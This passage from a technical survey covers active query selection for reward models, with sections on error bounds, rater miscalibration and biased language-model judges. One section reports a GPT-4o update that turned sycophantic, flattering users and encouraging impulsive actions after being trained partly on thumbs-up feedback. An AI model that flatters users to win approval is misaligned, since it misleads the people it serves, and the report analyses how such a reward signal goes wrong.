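Two answers to the same prompt, with rewards that differ by Δ, change places only if the errors in their predictions differ by at least Δ. At least one prediction must then be off by Δ/2 or more in the wrong direction. Since each prediction has a variance of at most d/n, the chance of this is at most exp(−Δ²n/8d) for each answer. Adding the two chances, and summing over all pairs of answers to the same prompt, gives

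expected ranking loss ≤ 2 Σ exp(−Δ²n/8d)

For 36 features and a gap of 0.5, one pair contributes 2 exp(−n/1,152), where n is the number of rated lists. Up to about 800 lists, this term is above 1 and gives no information. Beyond that, every additional 2,650 lists or so reduce it tenfold. It falls below 5 per cent after about 4,250 lists, or 17,000 ratings if each list has four answers.

The number of lists actually needed is probably much lower. The variance of the difference between two predictions in the same list is at most 2d/n. Applying the tail bound directly to this difference replaces the pair's term with exp(−Δ²n/4d), and 1,730 lists are then enough. If the noise is normal, the four answers share the list's variance equally, and their errors are independent, then the chance of a wrong order falls to 5 per cent after about 195 lists.

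The gap has a larger effect than any of these refinements because the bound grows with the inverse square of the gap, as in the search for the best item. Pools of similar answers contain many near-ties, which account for most of the bound even though few users would care about their order.

### Rankings and the factors K⁶ and K⁴

Mukherjee and colleagues proved corresponding results for queries in which a rater ranks the K answers instead of scoring them. The error is now the total squared error in the reward differences of all K(K−1)/2 pairs in a list. With probability at least 1 − δ, its largest value is of order

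K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n

and the expected ranking loss is at most

Σ exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d)

where C is an unspecified constant.

The error bound grows with the sixth power of K, the number of answers per list, so going from two answers to four multiplies it by 64. The data can hardly explain this increase, since a ranking of four answers contains the ranking of any two of them. Four of the six powers come from an earlier bound on the estimator, which Mukherjee and colleagues say "may not be tight in K". The other two come from the number of pairs in a list.

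The proof also discards information. It treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on) but uses only the first. When four answers are equally good, that choice carries 39 per cent of the information in the ranking. The proof then assumes that the choice carries the least information possible for rewards between −1 and 1.

The added d in the exponent has a similar origin. Mukherjee and colleagues give a second proof for absolute ratings that uses the same method as the proof for rankings. It replaces exp(−Δ²n/8d) with exp(−Δ²n/32d + 2d), which raises the requirement in the example from 4,250 lists to about 349,000, even though the ratings and the estimator are the same.

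In simulations, longer lists did not increase the ranking loss. In the largest pool, the average loss was 0.57 with two answers per list and 0.45 with five, although a list of five has ten pairs to get wrong instead of one. The difference is within the reported error margins, but an increase by a factor like K⁴ would have been easy to see. The larger bounds for rankings are therefore not evidence that ratings are better labels.

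### When earlier scores decide the next query

The proofs for Dope treat the rated items as fixed. Each rating error then has a fixed weight in the estimate, and independent errors tend to cancel. If the developer uses earlier ratings to choose the next item, the weights depend on the errors, and the errors may not cancel.

Suppose an item has a reward of 3, and each rating is 2 or 4 with equal probability. The developer stops rating the item if the first rating is 2 and collects one more rating if the first is 4. The final average is 2 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 2.75. Each rating is unbiased, but the final average is biased downward because the developer collects a second rating only when the first is high, so low first ratings are never corrected.

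Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that holds however the developer chooses the items. Let S = Σ x η be the accumulated noise, and let M again be the sum of x xᵀ over all ratings, plus λ on the diagonal. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment of the data collection,

S·M⁻¹S ≤ 2 log(1/δ) + log(det M/λᵈ)

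The bound is "self-normalised" because M, the yardstick for S, comes from the same data.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. For any fixed vector u, the quantity exp(u·S − ½ Σ (u·x)²) behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets favourable odds. Whichever item comes next, the expected value does not rise. Averaging over normally distributed vectors u gives

√(λᵈ/det M) · exp(½ S·M⁻¹S)

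which also has an expected value of at most 1. A gambler in such a game has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. Setting this expression to at most 20 and solving for S·M⁻¹S gives the bound for δ = 0.05. Because it limits the chance of *ever* reaching 20, the developer can check the results after each rating and stop at any time.

The confidence interval for an item's reward extends on each side of the prediction by √(x·M⁻¹x) times the square root of the bound, plus an allowance for shrinkage from ridge regularisation. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the term log(det M/λᵈ) is at most d log(1 + n/dλ) after n ratings, so it grows roughly like d log n. The table shows the effect for 36 features, 1,000 ratings, λ = 1, normal noise and 95 per cent confidence, leaving out the allowance for shrinkage.

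| What the intervals have to cover | Half-width, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One item, plan fixed in advance | 2.0 |
| 1,600 items at once, plan fixed in advance | 4.2 |
| Every possible item at once, plan fixed in advance | 7.1 |
| Every possible item, at any time, under any selection rule | 11.3 |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many ratings, and other reductions follow the same square law. Allowing queries to be chosen in any way therefore requires about seven times as many ratings for a pool of 1,600 items. The increase is smaller for a single item. After 100 ratings, an interval that stays valid under any stopping rule is ±0.34, compared with ±0.20 when the number of ratings is fixed in advance.

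Better mathematics could not entirely remove this loss of accuracy. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) proves that with two or more features, a factor of log n in the squared error is unavoidable in the worst case. According to *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023), arbitrary adaptive choices can increase the squared error of even a single weight by a factor of d. In *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023), Lattimore proved that the continuous-time version of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' bound cannot be improved in general. His experiments suggest the same is true for ratings that arrive one by one.

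These results are for the worst-case selection rule. The narrower intervals for fixed plans still apply to uncertainty sampling in a linear model with known noise, and to each round of RAGE.

### Beyond weighted sums

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) do not require the reward to be a weighted sum, but their raters give only good/bad labels. A robot first explores without any reward, producing a pool of items, each an action in a particular situation. A person then labels some of them.

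Let f(x) be the probability that the person calls item x good. An item is truly good if f(x) is above 1/2. Kong and Yang assume that f belongs to a known class of functions and that f(x) differs from 1/2 by more than a margin γ for every item. For example, γ = 0.3 if the person has a more than 80 per cent chance of labelling each item correctly.

The method queries the item on which two candidate functions could still differ most. It considers all pairs of functions in the class whose total squared difference on the items queried so far is at most β². The width of an item is the largest difference between the predictions of any such pair, and the method next queries the item with the largest width. For example, if two functions nearly agree on all queried items but give a new item probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, its width is at least 0.5. In a linear model the width is proportional to √(x·M⁻¹x),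 so the rule is the same as uncertainty sampling. The choice of items doesn't depend on the labels, so the developer can send out all the queries in one batch.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model classifies every item in the pool correctly after a number of queries of order

(D² + D log(1/δ)) · log²D / γ²

where D measures the complexity of the class. It is the larger of two quantities. The eluder dimension reflects how long a sequence of items can be if each one can still separate two functions that nearly agreed on all the earlier ones. The Kolmogorov dimension reflects how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. For linear and logistic models, D is at most proportional to d.

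The main step of the proof is to show that the widths of the first n queried items add up to at most about D√n. Widths never increase, because each query only rules out pairs of functions. The latest width is therefore at most their average, which is at most about D/√n. This bound falls below γ after about D²/γ² queries. After that, the remaining uncertainty is too small to put any item on the wrong side of 1/2.

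The bound does not depend on the size of the pool or on how good the robot's final behaviour has to be. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of reward observations needed to get within ε of the best behaviour grows as 1/ε². The difference arises because the reward here has only two values. Once an item is on the right side of 1/2, its estimated reward is exactly right, whereas a graded reward can always be estimated more precisely.

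The margin assumption is demanding for a pool of language-model answers, because some items will divide raters almost evenly and a single such item brings γ close to zero. The bound is 36 times higher for an expert who is right 55 per cent of the time on the hardest items than for one who is right 80 per cent of the time. With D = 36, γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 200,000 queries if the unspecified constant is 1.

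A small simulation needed far fewer queries. The active method took about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best behaviour, while a passive method took about 200. As the theory predicts, the error was smaller when the margin was larger. With the same number of queries, the average error was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

A convergence proof does not always show that a method saves labels. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) studies a rule that processes items one at a time and requests a good/bad label with probability 1/(1 + μ|x·θ̂|), where θ̂ is the current estimate. Items near the boundary almost always get a label, while an item with a score x·θ̂ of 4 gets one 20 per cent of the time if μ = 1. If a weighted sum separates the good items from the bad ones with a margin, the expected loss falls at the rate 1/n.

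Here, however, n is the number of items the rule has processed, including unlabelled ones. Raising μ reduces the share of labelled items at most in proportion to 1/μ, but for large μ the bound on the loss grows with μ². The theorem therefore shows that the rule works, but not that it needs fewer labels than labelling every item to reach the same accuracy.

### Gains in rate and gains in the constant

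If the error after n ratings is C/n, selection can reduce the constant C, which saves the same share of the ratings at every level of accuracy. Selection can also improve the rate, for example from 1/√n to 1/n, and then the saving grows with the accuracy required. Ignoring constants, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of ratings needed from 10,000 to 1,000,000 at the slower rate, but only from 100 to 1,000 at the faster one. The table lists what researchers have proved about rates, without constants or logarithms.

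| Reward function | Passive method | Passive error | Best possible active error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | Random draws | 1/n | 1/n |
| Smooth, with α derivatives | Any plan fixed in advance | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) |
| Constant except for jumps | Any plan fixed in advance | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/(d−1)) |
| Convex, with a few straight pieces | Any plan fixed in advance | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |

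The last row gives the largest error anywhere, and the other rows give the average squared error.

*Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (Castro, Willett and Nowak, 2005) contains the results for smooth functions and for jumps. A smooth function can be equally complicated everywhere, so early ratings do not reveal a region that needs more of them. The error therefore falls at the same rate with or without selection, and that rate is very slow when there are many features. With two derivatives and 36 features, the error after n ratings shrinks as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many ratings. Assuming the reward is a weighted sum of good features saves far more labels than any selection rule could.

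A reward with jumps is different because the hard part is learning the boundaries between regions, such as the one between a robot arm lifting a glass and knocking it over. Castro and colleagues spread half of the ratings evenly to locate the boundaries roughly, then put the other half near them. With two features, a tenfold reduction in error takes 100 times as many ratings with the best passive method, about 32 times as many with theirs, and 10 times as many at the theoretical limit. Repeating the refinement brings their method closer to that limit. With 36 features, though, error falls in proportion to the number of ratings raised to the power −1/36 for the best passive method and −1/35 at the theoretical limit, a difference too small to be of practical use.

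These rates describe the hardest function in each class, and a particular function may be easier. *Adaptive Sampling for Convex Regression* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) analyses each convex function of one variable separately. The number of ratings needed depends on the function's greatest curvature for a passive method and on its average curvature for an active one. A quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so active selection does not improve the rate. It does improve the rate for a function made of a few straight pieces, because all the curvature is at the kinks. The same should hold for concave functions, such as a reward that rises with the length of an answer up to a point and then falls. In experiments, the active method clearly outperformed evenly spaced queries only when noise was low or the budget was large.

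For weighted sums, Sabato and Munos (2014), in *Active Regression by Stratification*, showed how much the constant can improve. Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the pool, and define for each item

ψ(x)² = x·Σ⁻¹x · (average squared gap between ratings of x and the best linear prediction)

The first factor is large for items with unusual features. The second is large for items on which raters are inconsistent or the linear model is wrong. The best rule draws items in proportion to ψ, and compared with random draws it reduces the number of labels by a factor that approaches

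average of ψ² / (average of ψ)²

If ψ is the same for all items, as it is when they are equally unusual and equally noisy, this ratio is 1 and selection doesn't help, even with unlimited data. If ψ is 1 for 90 per cent of the pool and 10 for the rest, the ratio is 10.9/3.61, or about 3.

The ratio of labels needed by a passive learner to those needed by an active learner has no upper limit. In Sabato and Munos's example, a small share p of the items have a large feature value and noisy labels, while the others have the same label every time. A passive learner spends most of its budget on noiseless labels. Up to a constant factor, it needs 1/p times as many labels as the active learner, which is 100 times as many if p is 1 per cent.

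When the reward is not exactly linear, the coefficients fitted by least squares depend on which items were selected. Their method also corrects for this by reweighting the items. An item that is four times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling gets a quarter of the weight. The fit therefore still estimates the best linear approximation for the whole pool.

Because ψ depends on the unknown ratings, the method has to estimate it. It divides the pool into groups and uses m^(4/5) of its m labels to make a rough fit and measure the error in each group. This is 25 per cent of the labels when m is 1,000 and 10 per cent when m is 100,000. The remaining labels go to the groups in proportions based on the measured errors. The extra error from imperfect estimates shrinks as m^(−6/5), faster than the main term, so the method approaches the best constant for the chosen groups. In the two-stage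 method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the extra error from not knowing the ideal plan also becomes negligible as m grows.

Dope's advantage over uniform sampling is also a constant factor, about 34 in the 100-prompt example, whether the developer wants a typical error of 0.1 or 0.01.

### Missing lower bounds

An upper bound shows that a method needs at most a certain number of ratings, but only a lower bound can show that no other method would need far fewer. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case variance under least squares, which no plan fixed in advance can reduce below Dope's d/n.

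Mukherjee and colleagues proved upper bounds on the prediction error and the ranking loss, but not matching lower bounds. They believe Dope is near optimal, citing matching bounds of a similar form that other researchers have proved for a related problem, finding the best item with a fixed budget.

No lower bound for ranking that covers adaptive methods can match Dope's upper bound on every pool, because an adaptive method like RAGE can need far fewer queries when only one close pair is still undecided.

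Sabato and Munos leave open whether their error bound is the best possible. Their method's guarantee begins at roughly d^(5/4) labels, and they do not know whether every active method needs more than a constant multiple of d.

Neural preference models whose features change during training are the least understood. Kong and Yang's theorem allows such models in principle, but is useful only if D is small. They report a limited eluder dimension only for linear functions, generalised linear functions such as the logistic model, and polynomials of bounded degree.

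## When raters use the scale differently

Consistently generous or harsh raters violate the assumption that rating errors average zero, and can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answer A is worth 3 and answer B is worth 4. A generous rater scores one point too high, and a harsh rater scores one point too low. If the generous rater scores A and the harsh rater scores B, A gets a 4 and B gets a 3.

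| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 4 |
| Score from the generous rater | 4 | 5 |
| Score from the harsh rater | 2 | 3 |
| Average of both raters | 3 | 4 |

If the generous rater scores only A and the harsh rater scores only B, A gets a 4 and B gets a 3, so the worse answer ranks higher. If both raters score both answers, the averages rank them correctly. The averages also equal the true rewards, but only because these two raters' offsets cancel. Two generous raters would also rank the answers correctly, but their averages would be one point too high.

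### How much raters differ

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated rater offsets in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Among 1,394 raters, the offsets had a standard deviation of 10.8 points, or 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This may overstate how much raters differ in generosity. Raj centres the predicted rewards separately for each rater, so someone who happened to see better answers also appears more generous.

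Offsets of this size do little harm if a different, randomly chosen rater supplies each rating of an item, because they then act like extra noise. With ordinary noise of one point, they raise the variance from 1 to 1.19, so the same precision takes 19 per cent more ratings. They can do more harm when there are few raters, or when different raters rate different kinds of items.

Language models differ more in how strictly they grade than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores offsets. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was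 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. One person may use all of it while another stays between 2 and 4. In Raj's data, these differences in spread mattered less than the offsets. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the prediction error by 7.5 per cent, and correcting the spread as well raised the reduction to 8.6 per cent. Sunkavalli's models seemed to compress the scale severely, scoring the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact, since essays with very high human scores include some that the human rater overrated. A check with a second human rater confirmed compression on two of the four English sets, found none on the third and found the opposite on the fourth.

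Offsets can drift over time, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring raters' severity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session distort the labels. In PRISM, the offsets seem to have been fairly stable. Raj fitted corrections to the earlier 80 per cent of the ratings, and they reduced the error on the later 20 per cent by 7.6 per cent, almost as much as under a random split. A language model's offset can jump whenever its provider updates the model. In Sunkavalli's study, five changes to a newer model from the same company shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points. Having both models score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the smallest took about 100 essays.

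A positive offset can also hide differences between answers at the top of the scale, and no later correction can recover them. If a rater with an offset of +1 scores answers worth 4 and 5, both get a 5, and subtracting the offset turns both into a 4. In the threshold model with the earlier cut points, the same offset raises the chance of a top score from 62 to 82 per cent for an answer with a reward of 2, and the rating then contains 40 per cent less information. Ceiling effects can be complete, as they were for one of the four bioplastics in the odour study.

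Some inconsistency fits none of these patterns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator scored the same kind of minimal greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

### Centring and joint fitting

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score from all of that rater's scores. This works if every rater sees items of the same average quality. Suppose one accurate rater scores answers worth 4 and 5, and another scores answers worth 1 and 2. Subtracting the averages gives both pairs scores of −0.5 and 0.5, so the answer worth 2 appears as good as the answer worth 5.

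Random assignment gives raters items of about the same average quality only when each rater has many items. If rewards in the pool have a standard deviation of 1, the average reward of m randomly assigned items typically differs from the pool average by 1/√m. The difference is 0.22 points for 20 items, but for four it is 0.5, which is more than the typical offset of 0.43 that centring is meant to remove.

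A joint fit avoids the problem by estimating the items' values and the raters' offsets together. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, start from a model that the statistician R. A. Fisher used for crop trials:

score = value of the item + offset of the rater + noise

Least squares then fits all values and offsets together. Adding a point to every value and subtracting it from every offset leaves the fit unchanged, so MacKay and colleagues require the offsets to sum to zero. The solution is then unique if and only if a chain of shared items links all the raters. If one group of raters scores only essays and another only poems, the data cannot show whether the essays are better or their raters are more generous.

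MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 raters and 3,000 items on a scale from 0 to 100. With two raters per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six raters per item with plain averages, but only two or three with the joint fit. Asking raters how certain they were and giving confident scores more weight reduced the error by about another point. These conditions suit calibration well because each rater scored at least 400 items, which determines an offset very precisely, and the offsets had a standard deviation of 15 points, more than in PRISM.

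Raters in a crowd may score only a few dozen items each, so the developer has to plan how their items overlap. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected labels for 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 people. Each person labelled 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and the researchers planned for four people to label each ordinary comment. The reference comments ranged from supportive to genocidal speech, so nobody saw only one end of the scale.

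Six reference items take up 23 per cent of each person's work. If their values are well known and a single score has noise of one point, they determine a person's offset to within about 1/√6, or 0.41 points, which is barely better than assuming the person is average. Kennedy and colleagues obtained more precise estimates because people answered ten questions about every comment and the ordinary comments also overlapped between raters.

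With few ratings per person, it is better to correct only part of the estimated offset. Raj multiplies each rater's estimated deviation from the average by

ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of offsets between raters and V is the variance of the estimate for this rater. In PRISM, τ² is 115.7 and the noise in a single score has a variance of about 552. After five ratings, V is 110 and the correction is about half the estimated offset. After 20 ratings, it is 81 per cent. Raj treats each rater's spread in the same way.

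The average error in predicting a person's held-out scores was 25.5 points with one common scale, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person and 23.3 with partial correction. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common scale. Partial correction improved predictions with five or more ratings per person but made them worse with about three.

The method adjusts the output of a finished preference model, so it does not repair weights that biased ratings have already distorted. It also leaves each person's predicted order of answers unchanged, except in the rare cases where the fitted spread is negative. Partial correction mainly helps developers who need calibrated scores. To improve the ranking, they have to account for offsets while fitting the model.

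### Many-facet Rasch models

Subtracting an offset treats the scale as evenly spaced and unlimited. The many-facet Rasch model, which Kennedy and colleagues used, treats the categories as ordered steps instead:

log(P(score k)/P(score k − 1)) = θ_item − δ_question − α_rater − τ_k

A higher item value θ raises the odds of the higher score, while greater question difficulty δ, rater severity α or step threshold τ lowers them. Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. When a rater who is one unit stricter gives it one of those two scores, the score is a 4 in 27 per cent of cases. The model also handles the top of the scale better than subtraction does, because a generous rater's 5 is still evidence of a high value, but weaker evidence than a strict rater's 5.

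The model needs the same links between raters as a joint least-squares fit. It also assumes that a rater is equally severe on every question and every item. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this by having nine language models label comments from Kennedy and colleagues' dataset. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. But 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question needed a significant further correction. Relative to their overall severity, the models were generally stricter about whether a comment was violent or dehumanising, and more lenient in applying the overall label "hate speech". Reversing the order of the questions also made four models significantly stricter. A single offset per model is therefore too simple, at least for this task.

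A single offset removed some of the models' scoring error in Sunkavalli's essay data. The developer has people score some essays, measures the model's average deviation from the human scores, and subtracts it from the model's other scores. This reduced the average error over all models from 191 to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. At a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the uncorrected score from one of the strictest models. Correction reduced this to 10 per cent but wrongly passed another 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

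### What scores reveal without a model of the raters

All these corrections assume a particular form of miscalibration, and they can backfire. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, wrote that he "generally found it significantly harmful" to normalise reviewers' scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote this remark and ask what we can still learn from scores if each rater may distort the scale in any way that preserves the order. Many researchers had believed that only each rater's ranking remains useful in that case.

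Suppose two raters each score one of two items, and a coin flip decides who gets which. Neither rater compares the two items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better. If one rater always scores above the other, this method always picks the item that rater received, which is the better item half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing for every pair of items and every pair of raters.

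A randomised rule can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap))/2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and w is any increasing function from 0 towards 1, such as gap/(1 + gap). In the example with the generous and the harsh rater, one assignment gives A a 4 and B a 3. The gap of 1 points the wrong way, and the rule is right with probability 0.25. The other assignment gives A a 2 and B a 5. The gap of 3 points the right way, and the rule is right with probability 0.875. On average it is right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always choosing the higher score.

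The rule works because each rater would score the better item higher if they rated both. So if one assignment of raters to items produces a gap in the wrong direction, swapping the raters produces a larger gap in the right direction. The rule gives larger gaps more weight, so the gaps in the right direction outweigh those in the wrong direction.

Wang and Shah prove that the usual methods, which choose the item with the higher mean or median score, cannot guarantee better results than guessing, however many raters take part. A method that pairs the scores, applies the randomised rule to each pair and takes a majority vote can guarantee better results. Wang and Shah also extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores two of them. If every true order is equally likely, a method that uses the scores beats every method that uses only the rankings.

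The rule gives up accuracy in exchange for its guarantee. In a simulation with items worth between 0 and 1, it was right about 55 per cent of the time when one rater's scores ran a full point too high. With two perfectly calibrated raters, it was right only a little over 60 per cent of the time, although always choosing the higher score would have been right every time. Developers who can arrange overlapping assignments will learn far more from them. But the theorem disproves the claim that scores from miscalibrated raters contain no information beyond a ranking.

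### How selection can make bias worse

Active selection can expose a bias that would have cancelled in a random sample. Let δ(x) be the average error in the ratings of an item with features x. In least squares, the expected error of the estimated weights is

V⁻¹ · (average of x·δ(x) over the rated items)

Suppose each answer has one feature x and a reward of θx. In the pool, 80 per cent of the answers have x = 1 and 20 per cent x = 2. A language model used as the rater scores answers with x = 1 half a point too low and answers with x = 2 one point too high. Under random selection, the average of x times the rater's error δ(x) is 0.8 × 1 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0, so the estimate of θ is correct on average. The D-optimal design queries only answers with x = 2, because they determine θ most precisely, and its estimate of θ is 0.5 too high on average.

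Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse this effect for pairwise comparisons. Their solution is to estimate the judge's bias together with the reward and to choose queries that can separate the two. They describe the judge's deviation from human preferences by extra features with unknown weights. The Fisher information about all the weights then has three parts: A for the reward weights, D for the bias weights and C for the overlap between them. The information about the reward that remains after estimating the bias is

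A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ

The subtracted term is large when the reward and the bias would change the labels in nearly the same way. A design based only on A overestimates how much information such queries can provide.

The formula also applies to absolute ratings with rater offsets. Let rater j have an unknown offset b_j, so that a rating is y = x·θ + b_j + η, with noise of variance 1. Let q_j be the share of all ratings that come from rater j, and x̄_j the average feature vector of the items this rater scores. Then

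- A is the ordinary design matrix V.
- D is a diagonal matrix with the entries q_j.
- C has one column per rater, equal to q_j·x̄_j.

Multiplying out gives

A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ = V − Σ q_j x̄_j x̄_jᵀ

This is the average of (x − x̄_j)(x − x̄_j)ᵀ over all ratings. Only the differences between items that the same rater scored provide information about θ. When offsets are unknown, each rater's scores are therefore much like comparisons within a batch, except that they also give the size of each difference. As with comparisons, a constant feature drops out, so the developer can learn the overall level only from raters whose offsets are known.

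Suppose the pool has two kinds of answers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two raters give 50 ratings each. If each rater scores only one kind, the effective information is zero, because a difference in reward cannot be distinguished from a difference in generosity. If each rater scores 25 answers of each kind, the difference between the two rewards has a variance of 0.04, the same as without any offsets. V is the same under both plans, so an ordinary D-optimal design does not favor the second. A developer who uses active selection therefore has to choose who rates each item as well as which items to rate.

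The same algebra gives a simple way to fit the model. The developer subtracts each rater's averages from both the features and the scores, then applies ordinary least squares. Unlike plain centring, this accounts for differences in quality between batches. The raters need not share any items, provided the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the items vary enough within the batches.

Du and colleagues tested their design on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. They used stored judgments from 17 language models and tried 15 budget combinations, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from the model judge. Their criterion also gives more weight to errors that would change a language model trained on the reward.

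| Rule for choosing comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Information about the reward, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Information after adjusting for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Adjusting the design for bias reduced regret by 29.1 per cent compared with an otherwise identical design without the adjustment. The final fit allowed for bias under every rule, so the improvement came from the choice of queries. But Du and colleagues measured regret against a reward model fitted to other human choices, and accuracy in predicting the choices themselves hardly changed.

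The design also depends on knowing what form the bias takes. The researchers learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge labels, which they did not count towards the budgets. In a simulation, the adjusted design did worse than the one that ignored bias when past data was scarce, about as well when there were as many past observations as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many. Rater offsets are easier to handle because the developer knows who gave each score and does not have to learn the form of the bias.

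### Ratings that users volunteer

Users who give thumbs up or thumbs down choose which answers to rate. Suppose 80 per cent of users are satisfied with an answer. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users and 5 per cent of the others click, only 44 per cent of the clicks are thumbs up. If a flattering tone leads 3 per cent of the satisfied users to click, the share rises to 71 per cent, although no more users are satisfied. Flattery may also change users' judgments. Correcting each user's offset does not help if most users share the same bias towards agreeable answers.

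A bias of this kind probably contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

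In this account, the thumbs data is one likely cause among several. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only that signal. It still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI also tested new models on a small number of users before release and judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so these tests could share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well to it. It later said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good.

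## How many labels active selection saves in experiments

Researchers measure the saving by choosing a level of accuracy and counting the labels that each selection rule needs to reach it. Published results range from a twelvefold saving to needing almost three times as many labels as random selection. The saving depends heavily on the pool, the kind of label and what the researchers count as a cost.

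### Dope on simulated feedback

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope, their optimal design for whole lists, in four simulations, only one of which uses absolute ratings. In each, they measured the ranking loss per list and averaged it over 100 runs. They compared Dope with other methods, including uniform sampling, an optimal design based on each list's average features, and APO, which greedily reduces the largest error in any pairwise order.

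| Pool | Features | Simulated feedback | Closest rivals | Lists needed, Dope against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 random lists of 4 items | 36 | Absolute ratings | Uniform, average features, APO | No figure given |
| Random lists of 4 items | 36 | Rankings | Uniform, average features, APO | 60 against 100 |
| 2,000 Nectar questions, 5 answers each | 100 | Rankings | APO | 150 against 500 |
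| 2,000 Anthropic questions, 2 answers each | 36 | Rankings | Uniform, average features, APO | 300 against 1,000 |

With absolute ratings, Dope's loss fell fastest, but uniform sampling came close because of how the researchers built the pool. They drew six random numbers for each question and six for each answer, scaled both vectors to length 1, and used the 36 products of a question entry and an answer entry as features. Such feature vectors cover all directions about equally. In an infinite pool of this kind, uniform sampling would give every list a variance factor of exactly 36, the number of features, and would therefore be an optimal design by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. With 400 lists, Dope can only correct imbalances that arose by chance.

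Active selection has more room to improve results with rankings than with ratings, because a ranking provides more information when the answers in its list differ more. By the measure Dope uses for rankings, the most varied lists of four in such a pool can provide a third more information than the average list. Ratings don't have this advantage here because every feature vector has the same length.

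The savings of more than threefold were measured on real questions and answers, but with simulated feedback. Nectar is a public collection of questions with answers from several language models, and the Anthropic dataset contains pairs of chatbot answers. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a reward model to the preferences in each dataset, then used it to generate new rankings. They also compressed each question and answer from 768 numbers to 10 for Nectar and 6 for Anthropic. Unlike real raters' rankings, the simulated rankings therefore depended only on the features in the fitted model, and their errors followed the distribution that the model assumed.

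### Scores that become comparisons

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used much larger pools and a language model as the judge. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models each wrote an answer, and a selection rule picked two of the 30. The judge scored each of the two separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

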